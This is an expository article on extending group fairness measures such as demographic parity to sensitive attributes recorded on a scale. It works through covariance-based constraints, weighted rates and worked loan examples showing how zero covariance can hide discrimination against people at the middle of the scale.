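# Fairness measures for sensitive attributes that come in degrees

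## Group fairness and attributes that come in degrees

Group fairness is a family of statistical criteria for judging whether a decision procedure treats different parts of a population alike. Computer scientists wrote most of these criteria for classifiers, programs that use information about people to sort them into two classes, such as applicants who get a loan and those who do not. The criteria compare groups, such as women and men, that differ in a sensitive attribute, a trait such as gender, race or age on which the decision should not depend. But many sensitive attributes vary along a scale. Age is a number, skin tone varies continuously, and some people describe their gender as a matter of degree. A graded attribute is a sensitive attribute recorded as a number on a scale, and a person's degree is their value on that scale, for example 0.5 on a scale of woman-ness from 0 to 1. Researchers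 have proposed several ways of extending group fairness to graded attributes, and the same decisions can pass one of the resulting tests and fail another.

### Fairness between two groups

Write S for the sensitive attribute and f for the classifier's decision about a person, with f = 1 for the favourable decision and f = 0 for the unfavourable one. The positive rate is the share of people who receive the favourable decision. Demographic parity requires the positive rate to be the same whatever the sensitive attribute. For two groups this means

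P(f = 1 | S = woman) = P(f = 1 | S = man),

where P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given".

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to a bank for a loan, and the bank approves 100 of the men and 35 of the women. The positive rates are 50% and 35%, so the bank violates demographic parity by 15 percentage points. Suppose also that 120 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A bank with perfect foresight would lend to exactly these people, 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and would violate demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, count this against demographic parity. They also object that a decision maker can satisfy it carelessly. The bank could raise the women's rate to 50% by lending to 15 more women who will all default, which would not help those women.

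Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people who merit the favourable decision. Let Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would not. Equal opportunity requires

P(f = 1 | Y = 1, S = woman) = P(f = 1 | Y = 1, S = man).

If the bank approves 90 of the 120 creditworthy men and 30 of the 40 creditworthy women, both rates are 75% and equal opportunity holds, although demographic parity fails. The 15 careless loans would not change these rates. The stricter criterion that Hardt and his co-authors call equalized odds would rule out such loans, because it also compares approval rates among applicants who would not repay. After the careless loans, the bank would be lending to a third of such women and one in eight of such men. Both criteria depend on Y. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, warns that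 recorded outcomes often reflect existing injustice, and that equal error rates relative to a bad target do no good.

### What goes wrong when the attribute is a number

Now let S be the applicant's age, recorded to the day. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, point out that a continuous attribute leaves at most one observation at each value, so the usual way of estimating what happens at that value fails. If one applicant is 14,203 days old, the positive rate at that age is either 0 or 1, depending on a single decision, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from it about how the bank treats people of about that age.

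Rounding to whole years puts more people at each value, but it does not create a second group to compare with "age" in the way the formulas above compare women with men. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, a framework for training classifiers under fairness constraints, conclude that a statistic for a single continuous attribute needs to be compared with something that does not depend on the attribute, such as the positive rate of the whole population.

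The usual way around both difficulties is to cut the scale into bins and treat the bins as groups. The measured disparity then depends on where the cuts fall. Suppose there are equal numbers of people in their twenties, thirties, forties and fifties, with positive rates of 40%, 60%, 60% and 40%. Splitting them at forty gives 50% on each side, which is perfect parity, but splitting them at thirty gives 40% against 53%. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) add in *Fair Bubble Sort* that binning treats everyone in a bin as equivalent and ignores the order of the bins. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) add in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* that a tiny change in a person's degree of the attribute can move them into another group.

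Conventional categories are no more reliable than improvised ones. Much research on face analysis sorts people into lighter and darker skin, or into the six classes of the Fitzpatrick scale used in dermatology. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) argue that the people who fare worst differ from task to task, so no fixed set of classes can be relied on to isolate them. They keep groups but redraw the boundaries for each task, searching for the division of the scale that makes the groups' positive rates differ most.

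### Where the numbers come from

Graded values have three quite different sources. Some are measurements. Age is the obvious case. For skin tone, Shilova and her co-authors use colour coordinates, among them the individual typology angle, which combines a lightness L, from 0 for black to 100 for white, with a coordinate b that runs from blue to yellow:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b), in degrees.

A skin colour with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45°, and one with L = 35 and the same b has an angle of −45°. The Fitzpatrick classes correspond to intervals of this angle.

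Other graded values are probabilities of belonging to a group. An organisation that wants to check its decisions for racial disparities often does not know anyone's race and has to estimate, or impute, it. The common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and place of residence. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains, the method takes the share of people with that surname who belong to each group, multiplies it by the fraction of the whole group that lives in that place, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and 60% of people with a given surname belong to A. The person's neighbourhood holds 1 in 1,000 of all members of A and 4 in 1,000 of all members of B. The products are 0.0006 for A and 0.0016 for B, so the probability that the person belongs to A is 0.0006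 / 0.0022, or about 0.27. The calculation assumes that surname and residence are unrelated within each group.

LinkedIn uses such probabilities in production. Only about 6% of its members in the United States have reported their race or ethnicity, and this group is self-selected. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the yes-or-no indicator of membership with the estimated probability, so nobody receives a single racial label. The person above would count as 0.27 of a member when the company computes a rate for group A.

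The third source is the person's own rating. Pew Research Center (2024) asked people in the United States to place themselves on a scale from highly masculine to highly feminine. Among men, 11% chose the midpoint, which stood for neither or both equally, as did 15% of women. Another 4% of each group chose the side usually associated with the other gender. The survey had too few people who identify as neither a man nor a woman to analyse them separately. So most people in the middle of such a scale are men and women, and a degree of 0.5 does not by itself show that a person is non-binary.

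It is also not obvious what the number should measure. NatCen's *Gender Identity* (2025) reports that in Britain 66% of women but only 52% of men call being a woman or a man extremely or very important to how they think of themselves. How masculine or feminine people feel is a separate question, and the answers vary with age. The University of Bath's *Traditional gender norms remain strong but younger groups show signs of change* reports that 30% of men under 35 describe themselves as "very masculine", compared with 41% of older men. A man can feel very masculine and attach little importance to being a man, so the two questions would give him different degrees.

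A value of 0.5 can thus describe someone who rates herself halfway along a scale, or someone who either is or is not a woman, but the analyst cannot tell which. The arithmetic below is the same in both cases, but the right fairness measure may differ.

### Covariance, correlation and independence

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means:

cov(S, f) = E[(S − E[S]) × (f − E[f])],

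where E stands for the average over the population. It is positive if people with higher degrees tend to receive more favourable decisions, negative if they tend to receive fewer, and zero if there is no overall straight-line trend. Correlation, in its ordinary form, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both quantities. The division removes the units and keeps the result between −1 and 1, but it does not change the cases in which the result is zero.

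With two groups, coded 0 and 1, covariance is demographic parity in another notation. If a share p of the population belongs to the group coded 1, a line of algebra gives

cov(S, f) = p(1 − p) × (positive rate of group 1 − positive rate of group 0).

At the bank, with women coded 1, p is one third and the difference in rates is −0.15, so the covariance is about −0.033. It is zero exactly when the two rates are equal. Covariance is a natural candidate for graded attributes because the formula still makes sense when S takes any value, without bins and even if no two people share a degree.

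Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance. A decision is independent of the attribute when knowing a person's degree does not help predict the decision, meaning that P(f = 1 | S = s) equals the overall positive rate for every degree s. Independence always implies zero covariance. The reverse is true for two groups, but not always for three or more values. For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y now be X squared, so that Y is 1, 0 or 1. The mean of X is 0 and the mean of Y is 2/3. The products of the deviations are −1 × 1/3, 0 × (−2/3) and 1 × 1/3, which add up to zero, so the covariance is zero even though X determines Y. If X is a degree and Y is a loan decision, everyone at either end of the scale gets the loan and everyone in the middle is refused.

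### Four kinds of dependence

The conditions from "no straight-line trend" to "no dependence whatever" can be ordered by the kind of dependence they rule out. There are four kinds, each of which includes the ones before it. The narrowest is straight-line dependence, in which each step up the scale changes the positive rate by the same amount. The second is monotone dependence, in which the rate always rises or always falls with the degree, by steps of any size. The third is any dependence of the average decision on the degree, including rates that rise and then fall. The widest is any dependence at all.

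Zero covariance rules out every monotone relation between the degree and the positive rate, not just linear ones. Covariance equals half the average, over random pairs of people, of the difference in their degrees times the difference in their decisions. If the positive rate never falls as the degree rises, and rises somewhere, that average must be positive. However, covariance does not measure all monotone relations equally, because its size depends on the spacing of the scale. For example, income in dollars and the logarithm of income give different results.

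Kendall's rank correlation avoids this by keeping only the signs of the differences. Ferrara and his colleagues use it to build a fairness measure for rankings. They count the pairs of people in which the one with the higher degree ranks lower, subtract the pairs in which that person ranks higher, and divide by the total number of pairs. Their score is 1 minus the absolute value of the result, so when the attribute is age, a ranking gets a perfect score if the older of two people ranks higher exactly as often as lower. The score still measures overall direction. In the example of X and its square, Y falls as X goes from −1 to 0, rises as X goes from 0 to 1, and is the same at −1 and 1, so Kendall's correlation is also zero.

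Catching such a case requires looking at each degree separately. Jiang and colleagues propose a measure called generalized demographic parity, which takes the distance between the average decision at each degree and the overall average, then averages these distances over the population. For X and its square, the distances are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the measure is 4/9. For two groups, it equals the usual gap in positive rates multiplied by 2p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the population. The problem of the lone 14,203-day-old returns, however, because the average decision at each degree has to be estimated. Jiang and colleagues estimate it using people at nearby degrees as well, giving more weight to those whose degrees are closer. They prove that, if the average decision changes smoothly with the degree, the expected squared error of this estimate shrinks faster than the error from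 bins as the sample grows.

For yes-or-no decisions, the third and fourth kinds of dependence coincide, because the positive rate determines the whole distribution of a 0-or-1 outcome. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that this equivalence breaks down when the output is a number such as a price or a risk score. An insurer might quote every thirty-year-old 500 dollars, and quote half of all sixty-year-olds 300 and the other half 700. Both groups are quoted 500 dollars on average, but only sixty-year-olds are ever quoted 700. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) observes that equality of averages, or mean parity, leaves the other features of the distribution unconstrained. The difference also matters for decisions, since many classifiers apply a cut-off to a score. If the score is independent of the degree, so is every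 decision made with a common cut-off, but equal average scores do not guarantee this.

All four kinds have a counterpart for equal opportunity that considers only people with a favourable true outcome. Hardt et al. defined equalized odds as independence between the prediction and the attribute given the true outcome, and noted that this definition covers continuous attributes without modification.

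Opinions differ on which kinds of dependence a measure should exclude. Buyl and his co-authors regard the linear condition as a sensible choice for graded attributes, though they concede that it is a weaker form of fairness. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, treat the common fairness criteria as statements of independence. They therefore aim to exclude every kind of dependence, using the maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation obtainable after any transformation of both variables. In an intermediate approach, the auditor would name in advance the differences that matter, such as a gap between the middle of the scale and its ends, and test only for those. Critics of gender scales object to placing people on a line between woman and man at all, a step that all of these proposals take for granted when the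 attribute is gender.

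## The case for linear measures

The argument for covariance began with a practical difficulty in training classifiers. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wanted to train classifiers that obey rules like the "80%-rule", an American rule of thumb for detecting employment discrimination, under which one group's positive rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Training consists of many small adjustments to a classifier. Most of them change nobody's decision, so the positive rate stays the same, but when an adjustment moves a borderline applicant across the decision threshold, the rate jumps. The rate therefore gives little indication of which adjustment would make the classifier fairer.

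### Covariance as a training constraint

Zafar and colleagues replaced the decision by a quantity that changes smoothly. Many classifiers compute a score d from a person's features and approve the person if d is zero or more. The line or surface on which d is exactly zero is the decision boundary, and d measures the signed distance from it, so a clear approval has a large positive d and a narrow refusal has a small negative one. The constraint keeps the covariance between S and d within a threshold c:

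−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (Sᵢ − average of S) × dᵢ ≤ c,

where N is the number of people in the training data and the sum runs over all of them.

Zero covariance is a simple requirement for a linear classifier. Suppose a bank computes d as a × income + b × debt, plus a constant. The covariance of age with d is then a × cov(age, income) + b × cov(age, debt). If the two covariances are 4 and 2, zero covariance means that 4a + 2b = 0, so each unit of debt must count against an applicant twice as much as a unit of income counts in their favour. Because the constraint is linear in a and b, training remains a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. A limit on the ratio of positive rates does not keep the problem convex.

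The bank needs S only during training. It can leave the attribute out of the features it uses to decide, so it does not treat two applicants differently because of the attribute itself. Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem for employers or lenders who must meet a standard of accuracy. In this version, training minimises the covariance while keeping the classifier's loss, a measure of its errors, within a chosen percentage of the lowest attainable loss.

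They tested the method on two datasets. One, Adult, records whether each of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000, and the other records whether each of 41,188 bank clients took out a term deposit. As covariance fell, positive rates became more equal, usually with a small loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, they constrained gender and race together, which the methods they compared it with could not do.

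For the bank's clients, Zafar and colleagues coded the sensitive attribute, age, as either between 25 and 60 or outside that range. This compares the youngest and oldest clients, as one group, with everyone in between. Covariance with age in years would instead have compared older clients with younger ones.

### An average weighted by degree

Buyl and colleagues make the use of numbers explicit in their fairret framework. Demographic parity compares a group's positive rate with another rate, so they need something like a positive rate for an attribute that has no groups. They use

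E[S × f] / E[S],

which is an average of the decisions in which each person counts in proportion to their degree. If S is 1 for women and 0 for men, men drop out of both averages and the result is the women's positive rate. If S is a degree of woman-ness, a person at 0.5 counts half as much as a person at 1.

Suppose the bank has four applicants, with degrees 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and refuses only the first. The approved applicants' degrees add up to 1 out of a total of 2, so the weighted approval rate is 50%. The ordinary rate is 75%, because three of the four applicants get the loan. The approval rate is therefore lower when applicants with high degrees count for more.

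A single attribute such as age yields only one weighted rate, so Buyl and colleagues compare it with the overall positive rate. The overall rate is a reasonable baseline because it is the same statistic computed with equal weights. The constraint thus requires that weighting people by degree leave the positive rate unchanged. It holds automatically if everyone has the same degree, which is appropriate because an attribute that does not vary cannot be a ground for discrimination. It also agrees with the usual definition when there are distinct groups, because all groups have equal rates exactly when each group's rate equals the overall one. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) had already written demographic parity in this form, with one equation for each group.

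The link with covariance takes two lines. Multiplying out the definition of covariance gives cov(S, f) = E[S × f] − E[S] × E[f]. Therefore

E[S × f] / E[S] − E[f] = (E[S × f] − E[S] × E[f]) / E[S] = cov(S, f) / E[S].

If the average degree is not zero, the weighted rate equals the overall rate exactly when the covariance is zero. For the four applicants, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.125. Dividing by the average degree of 0.5 gives −0.25, which is the weighted rate of 50% minus the overall rate of 75%.

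Dividing by E[S] makes the apparent size of a violation depend on where the scale starts, although the starting point does not affect whether the constraint holds. Suppose half of the applicants are 30 years old and have a positive rate of 30%, and the other half are 50 and have a rate of 50%. The overall rate is 40%. Weighting by age gives 42.5%, which is about 6% above the overall rate in relative terms. For the same decisions, weighting by years since the twentieth birthday gives 45%, which is 12.5% above the overall rate, and coding the older applicants as 1 and the younger as 0 gives 50%, which is 25% above it.

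Dividing the covariance by the variance of S avoids this problem. The result is the slope of the straight line that best fits the decisions, here one percentage point per year of age, whichever year the counting starts from. For two groups, the slope is the difference between their positive rates. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They recode a dataset so that, with a probability the user chooses, no classifier later trained on it can have a parity gap above a chosen limit. The identity implies that the worst such classifier is the one whose decisions have the largest absolute covariance with S, so they train an approximation to that classifier and measure its gap on held-out data.

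### Other fairness criteria in the same form

Demographic parity is one of many criteria that compare a ratio of averages. Buyl and colleagues write the general ratio as

E[S × (α₀ + f × β₀)] / E[S × (α₁ + f × β₁)],

where the α and β terms may depend on a person's features and true outcome Y but not on S or f. They require this ratio to equal the same ratio computed without S. Filling in the four terms gives the following statistics, in which Z equals 1 for people with some characteristic that the decision maker may legitimately consider and 0 for everyone else.

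| Criterion | Quantity compared | Statistic | Denominator depends on f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Positive rate | E[S f] / E[S] | No |
| Conditional demographic parity | Positive rate where Z = 1 | E[S f Z] / E[S Z] | No |
| Equal opportunity | Positive rate where Y = 1 | E[S f Y] / E[S Y] | No |
| False positive parity | Positive rate where Y = 0 | E[S f (1 − Y)] / E[S (1 − Y)] | No |
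| Accuracy equality | Share of correct decisions | E[S (f Y + (1 − f)(1 − Y))] / E[S] | No |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved people with Y = 1 | E[S f Y] / E[S f] | Yes |
| False omission parity | Share of refused people with Y = 1 | E[S (1 − f) Y] / E[S (1 − f)] | Yes |
| Treatment equality | Wrongful refusals per wrongful approval | E[S (1 − f) Y] / E[S f (1 − Y)] | Yes |

When the denominator does not depend on f, the requirement is a linear equation in the decisions. If two scoring rules satisfy it, so does any weighted average of the two. The fair rules therefore form a convex set, which makes the best one much easier to find.

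The last three criteria lack this property. Predictive parity, for example, considers only people whom the classifier approves, and as *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) points out, the classifier itself determines who those people are. That work, from which the ratio form comes, handles such criteria by solving many separate problems, each with its own upper and lower limits on the groups' statistics, and choosing the best solution. Buyl and colleagues take a shorter route. They fix a target value c for the ratio, and the requirement becomes linear again. With predictive parity at c = 0.8, it is

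E[S × f × (Y − 0.8)] = 0,

so each borrower who repays adds 0.2 times their degree and each borrower who defaults subtracts 0.8 times theirs. During training, the target is whatever the overall ratio happens to be at that moment. Buyl and colleagues have no proof that this procedure converges.

The relation to covariance is also looser for criteria other than demographic parity. The constraint holds if S has zero covariance with both the quantity averaged in the numerator and the one averaged in the denominator, because S then cancels out. But it can also hold when these covariances are not zero. For example, the bank with perfect foresight discussed earlier lends to 60% of men and 40% of women, and every borrower repays, so predictive parity holds. Yet with women coded 1, S has a covariance of about −0.044 with both f × Y and f. Predictive parity holds exactly when degree and repayment have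 zero covariance among borrowers, and equal opportunity when degree and approval have zero covariance among the people who would repay.

Buyl and De Bie, who also co-wrote fairret, had worked out the linear part of this scheme a year earlier in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022). They call a fairness criterion linear if it requires some weighted average of the scores to be zero, with weights that do not depend on the scores. For demographic parity, a person's weight is S / E[S] − 1, which is 0 for someone of average degree and 1 for someone with twice the average. Criteria for age and gender can apply together, since each adds an equation.

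Their measure of unfairness is the size of the smallest rearrangement of a classifier's scores that would make the equations hold. Moving part of one applicant's score to another counts as a larger change the more their features differ. The measure can therefore distinguish a classifier that treats similar people differently from one whose scores follow real differences in the features, even when both violate parity by the same amount. In some of their experiments, particularly with equalized odds, using this measure gave a better balance between fairness and predictive power than earlier methods.

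### What linearity buys

The most important statistical advantage of covariance for graded attributes is that it doesn't require deciding which degrees are near enough to count together, a decision that smoothing and binning both require. Covariance depends only on the averages of S, f and their product over the whole sample, so its sampling error shrinks with sample size in the same way whether people have two distinct degrees or thousands.

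Those averages take little computation during training. The fairret framework processes people in batches, and when Buyl and colleagues compared batch sizes, about 1,024 people were enough for the average penalty to come close to its value on the full test set of 39,133. Very small batches were useless, since they may contain nobody from some groups.

A covariance penalty's effect on each person is also easy to see. A small increase in one person's score changes the covariance in proportion to the difference between that person's degree and the average. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, find the same factor in how removing one training example would change a network's predictions. The part of the change in a person's prediction that comes from the covariance constraint is approximately the removed example's deviation from the average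 attribute, multiplied by a measure of how closely the network's responses to that example and to the person are linked. At a bank with one third women, coded 1, each woman would have a weight of 2/3 and each man a weight of 1/3 in the opposite direction. With a graded attribute, people furthest from the average degree have the most weight, and a person of average degree has none.

The fairret framework can also cover several attributes with one constraint. It takes a list of numbers for each person, such as woman-ness, an indicator for each ethnic group, and age, and requires every weighted rate to equal the overall rate. This does not protect combinations of attributes. Suppose four people have scores of 0.7 (in groups A and B), 0.3 (only in A), 0.7 (in neither) and 0.3 (only in B). The average score is 0.5 in A, in B and overall, so the constraint is met even though people in exactly one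 group score much lower than the others. Membership of both groups can be added as another attribute to address this. Its weighted average is 0.7, so the constraint then fails.

A defender of covariance can add that it detects the form of discrimination people most often suspect. Worries about age or skin tone usually concern a disadvantage that grows, or at least does not shrink, along the scale, and zero covariance rules out every such pattern. The defender would accept that covariance can miss other patterns. Buyl and De Bie acknowledge that a non-linear dependence on a continuous attribute can go undetected, and according to an appendix to the fairret paper, the statistic would not detect discrimination aimed at people with a degree of 0.5.

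Linear measures also let people state how strongly they identify with a group, as Buyl and colleagues want, whereas most fairness tools require a yes or a no. The weighted average uses the stated degree directly. The same formula can serve as an estimator when S is the probability that someone belongs to a group, but that use rests on other assumptions.

### The fairret experiments

Buyl and colleagues train a classifier by adding an unfairness penalty to its ordinary loss and varying the penalty's weight. One family of penalties measures the violation directly, as the relative difference between each weighted statistic and the overall one. SmoothMax, their main example, approximates the largest of these differences. The other family measures the distance from the classifier's scores to the nearest scores that satisfy the constraint. The main example in this family uses the Kullback–Leibler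 divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities. Both penalties are zero exactly when the classifier satisfies the constraint.

They tested the penalties on four datasets, which cover bank marketing, credit card defaults, law school admissions and incomes in the United States census. The datasets range from 30,000 to 195,665 records. Age was a sensitive attribute in all but the law school data, alongside categorical attributes such as sex, race and marital status. The classifier was a neural network that received none of these attributes as input. The main text reports ten random seeds for each combination of settings, though an appendix gives the number as five.

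Three existing methods served as baselines. Two penalise general measures of dependence between the scores and the attribute. The third trains a second network to predict the attribute and rewards the classifier when those predictions are poor. As implemented, each baseline accepts a single categorical attribute.

For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both fairret penalties reduced the violations with little loss of predictive power, and the projection penalty did better than SmoothMax. The baselines did worse, which is to be expected, since they could account for only one of the attributes they were scored on. Buyl and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one attribute per dataset, and the projection penalty still had the best balance between fairness and predictive power.

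Predictive parity and treatment equality were much harder to achieve. SmoothMax never made the violations worse, but the projection penalty and the baselines usually worsened both fairness and predictive power. Overfitting explains part of this, since SmoothMax reduced the violations more reliably on the training data than on new data. In practice, therefore, linear measures are convenient only for criteria that are linear in the decisions.

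These results are better evidence about the training method than about graded attributes. Buyl and colleagues scored every classifier by the largest relative difference between a weighted statistic and the overall one, which is the quantity their own penalties reduce. This score could miss a classifier that refused middle-aged applicants while treating the young and the old equally well. It also does not measure any nonlinear dependence removed by the two baselines that target general dependence. The repeated comparison adds no evidence about graded attributes, because its single attribute was marital status in the bank data and sex in the other three datasets, and no experiment examined age on its own.

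### Scores and decisions

The discussion so far has treated a person's score and the decision about that person as interchangeable. The derivation for demographic parity concerns decisions, but Zafar and colleagues constrain distances from the decision boundary, and the fairret penalties apply to probabilities. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes replacing the yes-or-no decision with the score as a linear relaxation.

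Using scores in place of decisions is harmless if the lender decides by lottery. If it approves an applicant who scores 0.7 with a probability of 70%, and treats other scores the same way, each group's expected approval rate equals its average score, so equal average scores mean equal expected approval rates. Buyl and De Bie see some merit in constraining probabilities, because they reflect the classifier's uncertainty. But lenders normally apply a cut-off. Suppose four women have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and four men have 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so that both groups average 0.5. With a cut-off at 0.5, the bank approves three of the women and one of the men.

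A classifier can also have equal positive rates and a nonzero covariance, however large the training set. Suppose half of the women are at a distance of 1 from the boundary and half at −1, while half of the men are at 3 and half at −1. The bank approves 50% of each group, but the average distance is 0 for women and 1 for men. This contradicts Zafar and colleagues' claim that a classifier with equal positive rates will have a covariance of approximately zero if the training set is large enough. They do say that they observed the relation between covariance and positive rates only empirically, and that it depends on the classifier and the data.

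Where this matters, Buyl and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to use a steeper function to turn raw scores into probabilities, so that most probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 and behave almost like decisions. But small adjustments then have almost no effect on most people's probabilities, which brings back the difficulty that led Zafar and colleagues to use distances.

### Covariance in recent methods

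Covariance remains in use, mainly where training has to be fast or stable. Shi, Xie and colleagues apply a covariance penalty to data that arrive one record at a time in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction* (2026). Their procedure keeps running averages and never revisits earlier records. They warn that reducing the penalty term does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions, so they measure that gap separately. On the Adult data, the strongest penalty they tried cut the difference between men's and women's positive rates by 41%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for one type of classifier and 0.9 for another.

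When the output is a number, the cut-off problem doesn't arise, because zero covariance with a group indicator is equivalent to equal average predictions for the two groups. Shi and colleagues predicted the logarithm of hourly wages in American census data from 1980 to 2015. At a moderate penalty, the gap between the average predictions for men and women fell by 66% and the squared error rose by 2.75%, while the age gap fell by 47.5% and the error rose by 2.85%. At the strongest penalty, the gender gap fell by 91% and the error rose by 5.2%, while the age gap fell by 82% and the error rose by 8.3%.

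Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) provide evidence about the stability of training in *FairITR*. They train rules that choose one of several treatments for each person, using both a squared-covariance penalty and an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the first network's internal state. The adversary is the stronger tool in theory, since defeating it completely would make the treatments independent of the attribute, but such training is unstable in practice. On data from an email marketing campaign, disparity fell steadily as they raised the weight of the covariance penalty, although the largest weights also made the treatments less effective. Raising the adversary's weight reduced disparity at first, then generally increased it. On both datasets where they tried removing one of the two, the combination gave lower disparity than either alone.

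A related family of methods limits how much of the variation in a model's predictions the sensitive attribute may explain. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) splits a linear prediction into two parts. The first comes from the attribute, and the second comes from the other features after subtracting from them what the attribute linearly predicts. The user caps the first part's share of the explained variance. A cap of zero removes the first part, and a cap near one leaves the ordinary regression almost unchanged.

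*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* describes a 2018 method from this family that accepts several numeric attributes at once. The method works only for linear models and their kernel-based extensions, so it does not carry over directly to neural networks. Covariance also accepts numeric attributes, but the newer work on it makes little use of this. Chen and colleagues assume a yes-or-no attribute, as do Luo and colleagues in their main theorem, and Shi and colleagues divide age into four groups before computing any covariance.

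## What zero covariance can hide

In an appendix to the fairret paper, Buyl and colleagues consider people with a non-binary gender who rate themselves at 50% man-ness and 50% woman-ness. They acknowledge that linear statistics do not account for discrimination aimed specifically at people with these degrees. Such a person counts as "half as influential" as someone at 100%. The appendix gives no figures for this case. The bank in the calculations below is imaginary, and its figures and results do not come from the paper.

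### A dip in the middle of the scale

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank for a loan, and S is each applicant's degree of woman-ness. For simplicity, every man records 0, every woman records 1 and every non-binary applicant records 0.5. The bank approves men and women at the same rate and non-binary applicants at a third of that rate.

| Degree S | Applicants | Positive rate | Approved | Approved × S |
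|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 60% | 270 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 450 | 60% | 270 | 270 |
| All | 1,000 | 56% | 560 | 280 |

The applicants' degrees add up to 500, and approved applicants account for 280 of that total. The positive rate weighted by degree, E[S × f] / E[S], is therefore 280 / 500, or 56%. The overall positive rate is also 56%, so the covariance is zero and the bank passes the test with a perfect score.

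It would also pass with any other approval rate for the non-binary applicants. If the bank approves a share m of them, the weighted rate is (0.27 + 0.05m) / 0.5 = 0.54 + 0.1m, and the overall rate is 0.27 + 0.1m + 0.27, which is the same. Both rates would be 54% if the bank refused all 100 non-binary applicants and 64% if it approved them all.

"Half as influential" therefore understates the problem. It describes the weighted rate correctly, since a person at 0.5 has half the weight of a person at 1. But the test compares that rate with the overall rate, in which everyone has equal weight. As in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, a person's effect on the difference depends on how far their degree is from the average, so the non-binary applicants, whose degree equals the average, have no effect. A covariance penalty in training would do nothing to raise their scores.

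Adding man-ness as a second column does not help if it equals 1 − S. Its covariance with the decision is then the negative of woman-ness's covariance, so one is zero whenever the other is. The second column adds information only if the two ratings need not add up to 1. Suppose the non-binary applicants rate themselves at 0.3 on both scales. The rates weighted by woman-ness and by man-ness are then both 57.5%, above the overall 56%, which can happen only if people with low ratings on both scales do worse. If the non-binary applicants instead put 0 on both scales, both weighted rates are 60%. Whether the measure can reveal the dip depends partly on the design of the questionnaire.

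None of this can happen with two groups, as *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) also notes, but adding a single value between 0 and 1 makes it possible. Rank correlation can miss similar patterns, as Grari, Ruf and colleagues point out in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019). A ranking that mixed men and women evenly and put every non-binary person last would get a perfect score on Ferrara and colleagues' measure. The pattern need not be present in the data, either. *Fairness via Independence* (2024) observes that machine learning models apply their own non-linear transformations, which can further complicate the relation between attribute and prediction.

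### Unequal numbers at the two ends

The cancellation at the bank depends on equal numbers of men and women. Suppose that 650 men, 100 non-binary people and 250 women apply, and the approval rates stay at 60%, 20% and 60%. The overall rate is still 56%. The applicants' degrees of woman-ness now add up to 300, and those of the approved applicants add up to 160, so the approval rate weighted by woman-ness is 53.3%, compared with 57.1% when weighted by man-ness. An auditor would naturally conclude that the bank disadvantages women, although it approves women and men at the same rate.

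When both ends of the scale have the same positive rate r, the covariance simplifies to

share in the middle × (0.5 − average degree) × (m − r).

The covariance here is 0.1 × 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.008. The same 40-point disadvantage for non-binary people looks like bias against women or men, whichever group is smaller. If the two groups are the same size, the covariance is zero and the disadvantage doesn't show up.

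A misleading diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. Each extra approval adds the applicant's degree minus the average degree to a running total, and the bank needs to add 8 to bring the covariance to zero. A woman adds 0.7, a non-binary person adds 0.2, and refusing a man adds 0.3. The bank therefore has at least three ways to satisfy the constraint:

- It can approve 40 more non-binary applicants, which raises their rate to 60% and removes the actual disparity.
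- It can refuse about 27 more men.
- It can approve 11 or 12 more women.

The last option changes the fewest decisions. It leaves men at 60%, women at about 65% and non-binary people at 20%, and the covariance almost zero. A covariance penalty in training favours the same option, because it pushes a woman's score up 3.5 times as hard as a non-binary person's and pushes men's scores down. How far each score moves also depends on the features available to the classifier and on how much accuracy is lost. A correction might therefore help the right people, but a covariance of zero would not show whether it did.

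### Combinations of traits

Zero covariance can also hide discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a population split evenly by race and by gender, with the two independent, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women or white men. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and found that standard machine learning methods can produce similar violations on real data.

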